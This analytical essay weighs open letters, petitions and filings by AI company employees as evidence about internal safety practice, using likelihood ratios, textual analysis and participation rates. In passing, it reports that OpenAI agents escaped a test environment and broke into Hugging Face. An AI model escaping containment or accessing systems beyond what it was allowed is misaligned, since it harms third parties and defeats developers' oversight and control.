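# Open letters and court filings by AI company employees as evidence about internal safety practice

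## The statements, and what they could be evidence of

Since 2023, groups of current and former employees of the leading AI companies have published open letters, petitioned governments and filed papers in court about how those companies behave. Current or former OpenAI staff have signed all of the best-known statements, and people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have signed several. Some signatories complain about their own employer, while others ask a government for something their employer also wants.

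Outsiders can read these statements as evidence about internal safety practice, as well as for the requests in them. Internal safety practice covers how many people and how much computing power a company gives to safety, how it tests a model before release, who has the authority to stop a release, and what happens to an employee who objects. Outsiders mostly cannot see these things at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter signed by thirteen people in June 2024, argues that the companies know a great deal about the limits of their systems and have only weak duties to share what they know. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned similarly in its analysis of a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI developers. It argued that the models are opaque and regulators oversee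 little of their development, so the experts who work on them need protection when they come forward.

Two kinds of contract limit what those experts can tell the public. Confidentiality agreements bar employees from revealing company information, and non-disparagement agreements bar them from criticising the company, which can include criticism based on public facts. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* cites a report by the news site Vox that OpenAI had made departing staff sign lifetime versions of both to keep equity they had already earned.

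### The main statements

Eight collective statements (letters, petitions or court filings signed by a group) matter most here. One is an amicus brief, a filing by someone who is not a party to a case but offers to help the court. The signature totals depend on when they were counted, because several of the lists of signatories kept growing after publication.

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* counted nearly 500 signatories on the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the figure at 747 by the end of the Monday it circulated. Tech.co reported 113 signatories to the statement on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120. At least 37 of them were current employees of companies that opposed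 the bill. Former OpenAI employees also signed the April 2025 letter to two state attorneys general, which Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman wrote about.

The signature lists of 2026 are longer. "We Will Not Be Divided", about military uses of AI, had over 450 signatures when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* appeared, and nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The public list for "Pacing the Frontier" held 1,134 entries on the day of publication, when the GitHub user akrolsmir saved it (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gave 1,224 a day later, consistent with the "more than 1,200" in Fortune (2026), and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. But the letter of October 2026 has only three signatories.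 Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* named them and the bodies they addressed.

A dash in the table marks a figure that remains unconfirmed.

| Statement | Date | Addressee | Request | Signatories | Named / anonymous | Current / former staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter | 20 Nov 2023 | OpenAI's board | Directors to resign; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to return | 747 | – | 747 / 0 |
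| *Right to Warn* | 4 June 2024 | Advanced AI companies | Four commitments to protect staff who raise concerns about risk | 13 | 7 / 6 | 5 / 8 |
| SB 1047 statement | 9 Sept 2024 | Governor of California | Sign the bill | 113 to about 120 | Some anonymous | At least 37 current |
| Amicus brief, *Musk v. OpenAI* | 11 April 2025 | Federal court hearing the case | Consider their view of OpenAI's restructuring | 12 | 12 / 0 | 0 / 12 |
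| Letter to attorneys general | April 2025 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Stop OpenAI's planned for-profit restructuring | –, including people from outside OpenAI | – | OpenAI signatories all former |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" | Feb 2026 | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse military use for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight | Over 450 at first; nearly 900 by 10 March | About half and half, at 450 | All current |
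| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July 2026 | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 on the day; 1,324 by 2 Aug | 867 / 267, on the day | All current |
| Letter by dismissed researchers | 8 Oct 2026 | OpenAI's board members and three internal safety and mission bodies | Keep outside safety assessors, models that people can monitor, and open discussion | 3 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 3 |

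Of these requests, only those in *Right to Warn* and the October 2026 letter directly concern internal safety practice, since both are about how a company treats staff who raise concerns. The staff letter of 2023 and the two statements of April 2025 are about who controls OpenAI, which is a question of governance. "We Will Not Be Divided" calls for limits on what a customer may do with the models, and the other two statements call for government action. An outsider can try to infer internal practice from any of the eight, but for most of them the inference is indirect.

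### Three things a signature may show

A signature may show that the signatory believes a claim, that this belief rests on knowledge from inside the company, or that the claim is true. People often confuse these, as in the headline phrase "employees warn".

Signing a statement is fairly good evidence of belief, but usually of a narrower belief than the coverage suggests. Mowshowitz praised the drafting of "Pacing the Frontier" because people could sign it if they wanted the government to prepare tools, without agreeing that anyone should slow down now or taking a view on how bad the dangers are. Within months, the three dismissed researchers claimed in an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown. That looks like the same statement, but its signatories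 had asked only for the means to slow down.

A signature doesn't prove even the narrow belief. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took part in the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Within days he had apologised and signed the staff letter opposing the dismissal. People quoted by the Financial Times in The Irish Times said he had come under increasing pressure from staff to change his position. His signature may reflect a sincere change of mind, the pressure, or both, and which it was can't be determined from the list of names.

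It is harder to judge whether a belief rests on inside knowledge. The SB 1047 signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons. They may have had private test results in mind, but anyone who followed the public debate could have reached the same view. A group of academics who worked at none of these companies had backed the bill a week earlier. When *Right to Warn* appeared, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. Specific details usually suggest firsthand knowledge. In August 2024, two former OpenAI employees did cite specific incidents in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) to California's governor and legislative leaders.

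Employees with inside knowledge can still be wrong. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote that he believed the company had fired them "for prioritising safety" over its near-term interests. OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. Balesni may be sincere but wrong about the motive, because he has first-hand knowledge of his dismissal and his earlier work but not of what the people who made the decision were thinking.

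### What an employee can see

How much an outsider can learn from a signature therefore depends on the signatory's job. The public list of signatories for "Pacing the Frontier" includes OpenAI's head of safety and the head of Anthropic's team for stress-testing its alignment work (alignment is the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend). It also includes a recruiter, an account executive for public-sector sales and a content producer. All of them work at frontier developers, but only some are likely to have watched a safety test.

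A member of a safety team knows how many colleagues the team has and whether its experiments get the computing time they need, but probably cannot see the whole company's budget. A cut to one team may therefore look like a retreat from safety work when the company has moved the work elsewhere. The people who run tests know how many days they had before release and what they found, but they may never learn what executives did with the results. Staff in other departments may see little more than the document the company publishes.

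Governance is even harder for ordinary employees to observe. They can read the policies that management circulates and notice when it stops following them, but board discussions and legal advice normally stay with a handful of people. The account of Jasmine Wang, another of the dismissed researchers, shows how tightly such information is held. According to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI despedidos por filtración de datos* (2026), she had access to an executive's email only because OpenAI had delegated it to her for recruiting. She says that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI cited her access to the mailbox as a reason for dismissing her.

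Most employees see something of how the company treats people who object. They have read their own contracts, may have seen the papers a departing colleague had to sign, and notice who leaves after an argument. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang, Balesni and their colleague Tomek Korbak as writing that the way OpenAI announced their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Current employees can confirm or deny such a fear better than outsiders can, but they cannot see the personnel files that hold the reasons for any particular dismissal.

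Special assignments let employees see more than their usual work does. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The October letter covers the part that Korbak and Balesni played in the investigation. Its signatories call the inquiry unprecedented and say the company defined its internal rules as it went along, which hardly anyone outside the inquiry could have observed. They also claim that people who work on safety see the risks before anyone else. That is plausible for test results, but working on safety gives them no better view of the board.

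### How far a statement should move an outsider

An outsider can weigh a statement using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

The claim to test is that a company's internal safety practice is worse than the company says, by enough to change what a regulator, customer or job applicant would do. The comparison is with the company's public account, not an outside ideal, so the claim does not cover a developer that openly admits to thin testing. One provision of the whistleblower bill before the California committee used a similar test, protecting employees who disclose misstatements about how a developer manages critical risks.

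The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider has no idea whether practice at a company is materially worse than the company says, and so starts with even odds. Suppose also that employees have a 30% chance of publishing a critical letter within a year if practice is worse, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5, so a letter moves the odds to 1.5 to 1 and raises the probability that practice is worse from 50% to 60% (1.5 divided by 2.5). If the 20% chance were instead 10%, the ratio would be 3, the odds would become 3 to 1, and the probability would rise to 75%. These percentages only illustrate the method. Nobody has measured them for any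 AI company.

The strength of a letter as evidence depends on the ratio between its chances in the two cases, not on its rarity alone. Chances of 3% and 1% give the same ratio as 30% and 10%, so a surprising event may be weak evidence if it would be nearly as rare in either case. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An outsider who begins at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) ends at about 43% after a ratio of 3, and at about 27% after a ratio of 1.5. The absence of a letter is also some evidence. With the 30% and 20% of the first example, a year without a letter has a ratio of 70 to 80, which lowers an even chance to about 47%.

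Employees would probably have written some letters whether or not the company's practice was materially worse than it says. If the chance of such a letter is 85% when practice is worse and 80% when it is not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the letter raises a 50% probability that practice is worse to only 51.5%. The signatories may be sincere and expert, and their request may be a good one, but their letter is almost no evidence of whether practice is good or poor.

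"Pacing the Frontier" seems to be close to this case. Its signatories were worried about competition between companies and countries and about the automation of AI research, which put pressure on careful and careless developers alike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Staff could easily have signed a statement that management supported, whatever the state of their company's testing. "We Will Not Be Divided" also had an outside trigger. According to its signatories, quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI to get what Anthropic had refused. That gave staff at either company a reason to write, however well it ran its safety tests.

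A statement's likelihood ratio depends on the claim being assessed. The *Right to Warn* signatories protested against contracts that stopped them from speaking, and such a protest is much more likely at companies that use those contracts. The letter's ratio is therefore clearly above 1 for claims about how companies treat employees. It is much nearer to 1 for claims about the quality of testing before release, since employees could object to restrictive contracts whether the tests were good or bad.

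The same reasoning applies to the dispute of October 2026. Three people who lose their jobs publicly have reason to contest their dismissal whether or not the company treated them fairly, so the existence of their letter is weak evidence of unfair treatment. OpenAI's denial is also weak evidence, because a company would deny punishing dissent whether or not it had done so. Claims that a document, a record or another witness can confirm or refute may be stronger evidence. Wang says that she asked OpenAI's IT staff to remove her access to the executive's mailbox and that they did not act. The company's records should show whether she made the request, and a record of it is much more likely to exist if her account is accurate than if it is not.

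## What the letters say, and what they leave out

A statement is most useful to outsiders when they can check its claims. *Right to Warn* contains few checkable claims, and the firmest are about confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation. It contains nothing about how many people or how much computing power any company gave to safety, or how any company tested a model. "Pacing the Frontier" contains even less about what companies do.

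### *Right to Warn*, sentence by sentence

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has fourteen sentences of argument, followed by four principles that the signatories want companies to adopt. The table paraphrases the argument sentence by sentence and sorts the sentences by kind. Claims about the law or the public record have their own label because anyone can check them without an insider's help.

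| What the signatories write | Kind of assertion | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could bring humanity unprecedented benefits | General view | Future events |
| The technology also poses serious risks | General view | Future events |
| The risks run from deeper inequality and misinformation to loss of control and possible extinction | General view | Research and future events |
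| Companies, governments and other experts have acknowledged these risks | Public record | The nine references in the letter |
| Guidance from scientists, policymakers and the public could reduce the risks enough | General view | Future events |
| Companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and special governance structures will not change that | Incentives | In part, company finances and governing documents |
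| Companies hold a great deal of private information about capabilities, safeguards and levels of risk | Company conduct | Internal documents |
| They have weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society | Law | Statutes and agreements |
| Not all of them will reliably share it by choice | Incentives | What they go on to publish |
| Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few who can hold companies to account | General view | Argument |
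| Broad confidentiality agreements stop the signatories from raising concerns with anyone but the companies | Company conduct | The agreements |
| Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated | Law | Statutes |
| Some signatories fear retaliation because of past cases in the industry | Company conduct | Records of past cases |
| Other people have met and spoken about these problems before | Company conduct | Earlier public statements |

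That makes five general views, two claims about incentives, three about the law or the public record, and four about company conduct. Another reader might sort one or two rows differently.

The four claims about conduct differ a lot in how much an outsider can learn from them. Nobody is likely to dispute that AI developers hold private information about their models. The signatories write that this information covers "the adequacy of their protective measures", but they assert only that companies know how adequate the measures are, not that the measures fall short. The claim that other people have spoken out before can be checked but is not very informative.

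The letter's claim about confidentiality agreements is the easiest to verify, because a copy of a contract could settle most of it. Vox had published leaked OpenAI documents the month before. The claim about retaliation is harder to check, because the signatories only report their fear and name none of the past cases that they say caused it.

The signatories come closest to criticising safety work itself when they write that they can raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They write "may", so they do not assert that the companies are failing. They name no company in the fourteen sentences, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear only beside the signatories' names.

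Other people made more specific claims at the time. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing resources to safety research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from the team that studied how to control much more capable models, said in a podcast interview that the company had broken the promise. In July 2024 five senators, citing press reports, sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would keep the promise (U.S. Senate, 2024).

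Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed *Right to Warn* and helped organise it, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In August 2024, two months after the letter appeared, he told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do whatever a human can), and that only about 16 remained. A personnel list could confirm or refute that number, but *Right to Warn* contains no staffing claim that could be tested this way.

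### The four principles and their reception

The signatories ask each company to commit to four things:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits that people have already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
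3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

The signatories attach conditions to the fourth principle. They accept that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, they argue, employees should be free to take their concerns to the public.

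A demand can imply a complaint, since people rarely ask for something they already have, but the complaint may not be about the signatory's own employer. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic, wrote in a public post that he signed because he wanted all frontier developers to meet a higher standard and wanted to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI. He said he had nothing to warn about at Google DeepMind or Anthropic and no specific criticism of their attitudes to whistleblowers. At least one of the thirteen signatures is therefore not evidence of bad practice at the signatory's own workplace.

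Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter as outside experts. Their support shows that they took the risks seriously and found the demands reasonable, but they did not claim to describe current practice at any company.

Most of the argument was about the fourth principle. Mowshowitz thought the first three should be uncontroversial, though he doubted companies would manage the third, and he thought the fourth asked a lot. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected more strongly, writing that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will" and that a narrower right to discuss risk without confidential material would have been enough.

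Achiam somewhat overstated the case, because the signatories accept that employees should use an adequate internal process first. But they do not explain who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and in practice that could be the employee with something to disclose.

Achiam also disputed the signatories' account of life inside the companies. He said staff at frontier developers had always been free to talk publicly about the risks of AGI, with their leaders' support, as long as they protected confidential information. The signatories write that confidentiality agreements block them from voicing concerns. Both accounts could be accurate if staff could discuss the dangers of AI in general but not what their own company was doing about them. The second kind of information matters more to outsiders who want to know about internal safety practice.

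### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on the day the letter came out. In a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems". She agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said OpenAI would keep talking to governments and civil society. She also mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to its Safety and Security Committee, led by board members and senior safety staff. OpenAI had announced the committee the week before.

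The hotline is the part of OpenAI's reply most relevant to the demands. In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, noting that by the company's own account it had introduced the hotline in March, before *Right to Warn* appeared (U.S. Senate, 2024). Some kind of anonymous channel therefore existed when the signatories asked for one. But they had asked for anonymity that employees could verify, and for a route to regulators and an independent organisation as well as to the board. OpenAI's reply did not address those points. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received and how many had reached the board. Outsiders would have learned much more from those answers than from the fact that the hotline existed.

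OpenAI did not contest the claim about contracts and had already conceded part of it. After the Vox report in May, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the exit agreements. The company promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release former employees from them. It also said it had never taken back equity that anyone had already earned.

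Mowshowitz called OpenAI's June statement a non-response and preferred Google's decision not to comment. That criticism is a little unfair. The signatories had not accused OpenAI of any particular failure in testing or staffing, so it could reply in general terms.

### The text of "Pacing the Frontier"

The version of "Pacing the Frontier" on its own website is seven sentences long. Its signatories express the general views that AI could greatly improve the future but might not, that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They add that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, which is a claim about incentives, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the frontier.

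In the only sentence specifically about the companies, the signatories say that the leading developers believe they could be close to automating AI research. This is a claim about what the companies expect, not how they handle safety, and the signatories accuse no company of wrongdoing. The statement ends with one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

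Little of this depended on private knowledge. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had published research in June arguing that its models already wrote most of its code and that the world lacked the tools to pace such an acceleration. One of the employers had therefore already publicly made the employees' central point about missing tools.

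The statement also leaves out the most striking safety failure of that month, the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had recently disclosed. Nolan reported that the episode seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. The drafters may have settled the text before the disclosure, but more than a thousand people signed it afterwards without any mention of the break-in.

### Why the specifics are missing

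The *Right to Warn* signatories cite confidentiality as their reason for not saying more. OpenAI's lifetime exit agreements banned criticism of the company. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, they also barred people from doing anything that might damage the company's finances or reputation, and from acknowledging that the agreements existed. The equity at stake could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI promised to release former staff from non-disparagement clauses less than two weeks before the letter appeared, but this did not remove their separate duty to keep company information confidential.

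The law gives little protection to employees who speak out. As the signatories point out, whistleblower rules mostly cover reports of illegal activity, and a company can rush a safety test without breaking any law. People tend to be more specific where a legal channel exists. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, about the company's employment agreements. Warren and Trahan quote the disputed terms, which required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and to give up payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. The complaint concerned a specific rule that the regulator could enforce, so the whistleblowers had good reason to set out the exact terms.

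Group drafting also tends to remove detail, because each signatory must be willing to sign every sentence. On the day *Right to Warn* came out, Kokotajlo gave the New York Times a specific allegation that the letter does not contain. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had begun testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft did this without approval from the "deployment safety board", a joint body of the two companies meant to review new models for major risks. Microsoft denied that the tests used any OpenAI model, although Warren and Trahan wrote that it later reversed its position. A signatory from Google DeepMind could hardly have vouched for Kokotajlo's secondhand claim about the missing approval.

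"Pacing the Frontier" had to be acceptable to far more people. Mowshowitz thought it went about as far as a letter could without losing signatories. It refers to "pacing", avoids words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and does not spell out the worst dangers. Nolan called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the unsettled policy climate in Washington might be a reason.

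As a result, people with quite different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the statement's website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when slowing down might be necessary, but that the world needed a plan for doing it. Achiam, who had called *Right to Warn* a serious error two years earlier, also signed.

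The drafters wrote both documents to ask for something, so the signatories did not have to prove that any company's tests were bad. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had hoped for an account of the dangers of AI and found a letter about contracts, which he called "baffling". But a letter on the subjects he wanted, such as bias and misinformation, would not necessarily have described how a company tested its models. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer that people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries to their companies' products and decisions, and that they say little about what safe development would look like.

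### What the silence is worth

Outsiders disagree about what the lack of detail means. Sceptics think employees who knew of serious failures would have described them, so a vague letter suggests they had little to describe. Sympathetic readers reply that people under strict confidentiality agreements would write exactly this kind of letter. Platformer also mentioned that possibility, and Newton predicted that people would read their existing views on AI safety into the letter.

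A likelihood ratio can show how much an outsider should infer from the absence of damaging details in a critical letter. If the signatories could speak freely, perhaps 60% of such letters would contain a damaging detail when practice is materially worse than the company says, and 10% would when it is not. A letter without such details then has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 90, or about 0.44, which lowers the probability that practice is worse from 50% to about 31%. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented to show the method.

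If confidentiality agreements suppress nearly all the details, perhaps 5% of letters contain one when practice is worse and 1% when it is not. The likelihood ratio for a letter without details is then 95 to 99, or about 0.96, which lowers an even chance that practice is worse only to about 49%. Strict agreements therefore remove most of the reason to count missing details against the signatories' claim. The missing details still do not support the claim, because employees under the same agreements at a careful company would probably also write a vague letter.

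A letter without damaging details can be slight evidence of worse practice if careless companies restrict what staff can say much more tightly than careful ones do. Suppose such details appear in 5% of letters from careless companies and 10% of letters from careful ones. The likelihood ratio for a letter without them is then 95 to 90, or about 1.06. If the rate for careful companies stayed at 10%, the ratio could not exceed 100 to 90, or about 1.11, even if careless companies suppressed every detail.

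In that case the real evidence would be the strictness of the contracts, which an outsider can examine directly. That strictness does not seem to reveal much about testing. AIWI traces OpenAI's practice on departure agreements back to 2017, years before the company could have been rushing a chatbot to market, and VentureBeat noted that other technology companies use some similar agreements. The contracts are much better evidence of how OpenAI treated potential critics.

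Confidentiality only partly explains why *Right to Warn* gives so few specifics. The signatories could have cited the OpenAI documents that Vox had already published, but did not. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit agreement, and he made his allegation about Bing in an interview the day the letter was published. Nanda had nothing to report. The signatories would probably have left out most specifics even if they had been free to include them, because they were asking for a set of rules.

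For that reason, the letter's silence should count only slightly against the claim that testing or staffing was worse than OpenAI said, and nothing in the letter supports that claim. An outsider should judge Kokotajlo's later staffing figure as his own testimony, and should not give the letter extra weight because one of its signatories later said more.

### Words the signatories did not write

*Right to Warn* contains so few specific accusations that it has been easy for others to add them when describing it. The clearest example is Warren and Trahan's letter of 8 August 2024, in which they wrote that "last month" a group of current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter announcing that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". *Right to Warn* does not contain those words, and it was published on 4 June, two months before their letter.

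Warren and Trahan's footnote cites the New York Times report, not the letter. In that report, as reprinted by the NZ Herald, the words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he resigned in April. He had already written in his profile on LessWrong, an online forum, that he quit "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Gizmodo reported. On the day of the letter he repeated the point in a post, and he told the Washington Post that he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", as Verma and Tiku reported in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*.

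The mistake presents Kokotajlo's reason for resigning as the announced view of the whole group, which included four people who still worked at OpenAI. Some of them may well have agreed with him, but signing the letter does not show that they did. The mistake is easy to understand, since the New York Times covered the letter, the group and his resignation in one article.

Kokotajlo and another former employee later expressed a similar judgement in a joint letter to California's governor. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that they had resigned because they "lost trust" that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. That is direct evidence of what two people believed. Warren and Trahan could not have been quoting it, because the letter came later in August.

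Smaller changes of this kind are common in the coverage. The podcast Your Undivided Attention said *Right to Warn* accused the leading companies of "prioritizing profits over safety". Members of the group said in interviews that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first, but the letter refers only to financial incentives to avoid oversight, which a company can have without acting on them. DailyAI's *Former OpenAI employees publish ‘Right to Warn’ open letter* went further and invented a quotation in which the signatories say they have "seen stuff that scares us". The letter doesn't say that any signatory had seen something frightening.

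Notebookcheck's headline about "Pacing the Frontier", *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, also misstates the request. The employees wanted the government to help build the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, as the article itself correctly reports.

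## What the number of signatories shows

The number of signatories means little without the number of people who could have signed. Dividing the first by the second gives the participation rate, which allows a fair comparison between a company of 800 people and one of 8,000, but the available headcounts for AI companies are poor. News coverage of "Pacing the Frontier" led with the total, which impressed people who follow the industry. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such strong consensus among bitter rivals was a warning people should heed.

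### Headcounts and participation rates

In June 2024, four current and seven former OpenAI employees signed *Right to Warn*, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's 'serious risks'*. All four current employees signed anonymously. CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026* puts OpenAI's staff at roughly 770 at the start of 2024 and more than 1,500 late that year. If the company grew steadily, it had about 1,100 employees in June, and the four signatories were about 0.4% of them. Even if growth was uneven, the share should be close to the range of 0.3% to 0.5%, provided those headcounts are right.

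Observer (2024) reported in mid-2024 that LinkedIn showed over 2,000 OpenAI employees, which would cut the rate to 0.2%. But LinkedIn users enter their own employers, so its totals can include contractors, people who have left and people who never worked there. LinkedIn probably overstates headcounts at fast-growing, fashionable companies.

The same gap is wider in 2026. The Financial Times, as cited by Fortune (2026), put OpenAI's headcount at about 4,500 in March, with a plan to reach about 8,000 that year. Steady hiring towards that target would have brought it to about 6,000 by the end of July, but LinkedIn showed 10,473. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) estimates 10,021 for June. This is weak support for the LinkedIn figure, because Revelio Labs classifies OpenAI as a financial services company and gives a 2023 figure of 2,811, more than three times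 the 770 or so people who worked there at the end of that year.

For "Pacing the Frontier", the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated signing rates from LinkedIn headcounts on the day of publication, and Mowshowitz reproduced them. Trask's signature counts are slightly higher than the 533, 330 and 191 in the copy that akrolsmir saved that day, perhaps because he counted later. He also used his browser's search function, which would have included company names in the comments.

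| Statement | Company | Signatories | Headcount | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, Nov 2023 | OpenAI | 747 | About 770 | 97% |
| *Right to Warn*, June 2024 | OpenAI, current staff | 4 | About 1,100, interpolated | 0.4% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.3% |
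| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | OpenAI | 350 | About 6,000, interpolated | 5.8% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 (LinkedIn) | 1.9% |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Meta | 62 | – | – |

More people signed after the first day, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) gives 394 OpenAI signatories by October. That is 3.8% of the LinkedIn headcount, 6.6% of the interpolated headcount and 8.8% of the March figure. An outsider could reasonably estimate the rate at between 4% and 9%, probably around 6%. If LinkedIn overstates Anthropic's staff as much as it seems to overstate OpenAI's, Anthropic's rate was nearer 17% than 10%, but there is no payroll figure for Anthropic to check this against.

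The Google figure is the least reliable of Trask's three. Most of the Google signatories give their employer only as "Google", and some work outside DeepMind, such as a security executive in the cloud business. DeepMind's count is therefore below 199 by an unknown amount, and the headcount may cover a different group of people. Trask left Meta out. Its 62 signatories include a network engineer and someone from Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality business, as well as AI researchers. If all 62 worked in an AI division of 2,000 people, the rate would be about 3%. In a division of 5,000, it would be about 1.2%.

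Before OpenAI dismissed her, Jasmine Wang guessed that she and 1,385 others made up 8% to 10% of all employees of frontier developers, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 employees. Trask's LinkedIn figures add up to 26,259 for three companies alone, so one of the two totals is far off. Wang had reason to want a high rate, but the known errors in LinkedIn data all lower Trask's rates.

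### From a rate to an opinion

A participation rate is not the share of employees who agree with a statement. If everyone who signs is sincere, the two are related like this:

participation rate = share of staff who agree × chance that someone who agrees signs

Anthropic's 9.8% signing rate could mean that 20% of its staff agreed and about half of those signed, or that 98% agreed and one in ten of those signed. The rate gives a minimum for the share of employees who agreed but no maximum, because employees who agree may never see the statement, may avoid petitions on principle, or may mean to sign and forget.

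Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's, but this does not show that its staff were three times as worried. Signing may have been easier at Anthropic because its chief executive signed too. Staff also move between the companies. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed *Right to Warn* in 2024 as former OpenAI employees, and "Pacing the Frontier" lists them under Anthropic. When worried people leave OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI's rate falls and Anthropic's rises, even if nobody has changed their mind.

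The choice of denominator can matter more than any of this. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about 16 people at OpenAI still worked on AGI safety. If all four current employees who signed *Right to Warn* were in that group, a quarter of it signed, compared with 0.4% of the company. The four signed anonymously, so outsiders can't tell which figure is relevant. It would be serious if a quarter of the people responsible for safety complained about secrecy, but four complaints among 1,100 employees of every kind would be much less surprising.

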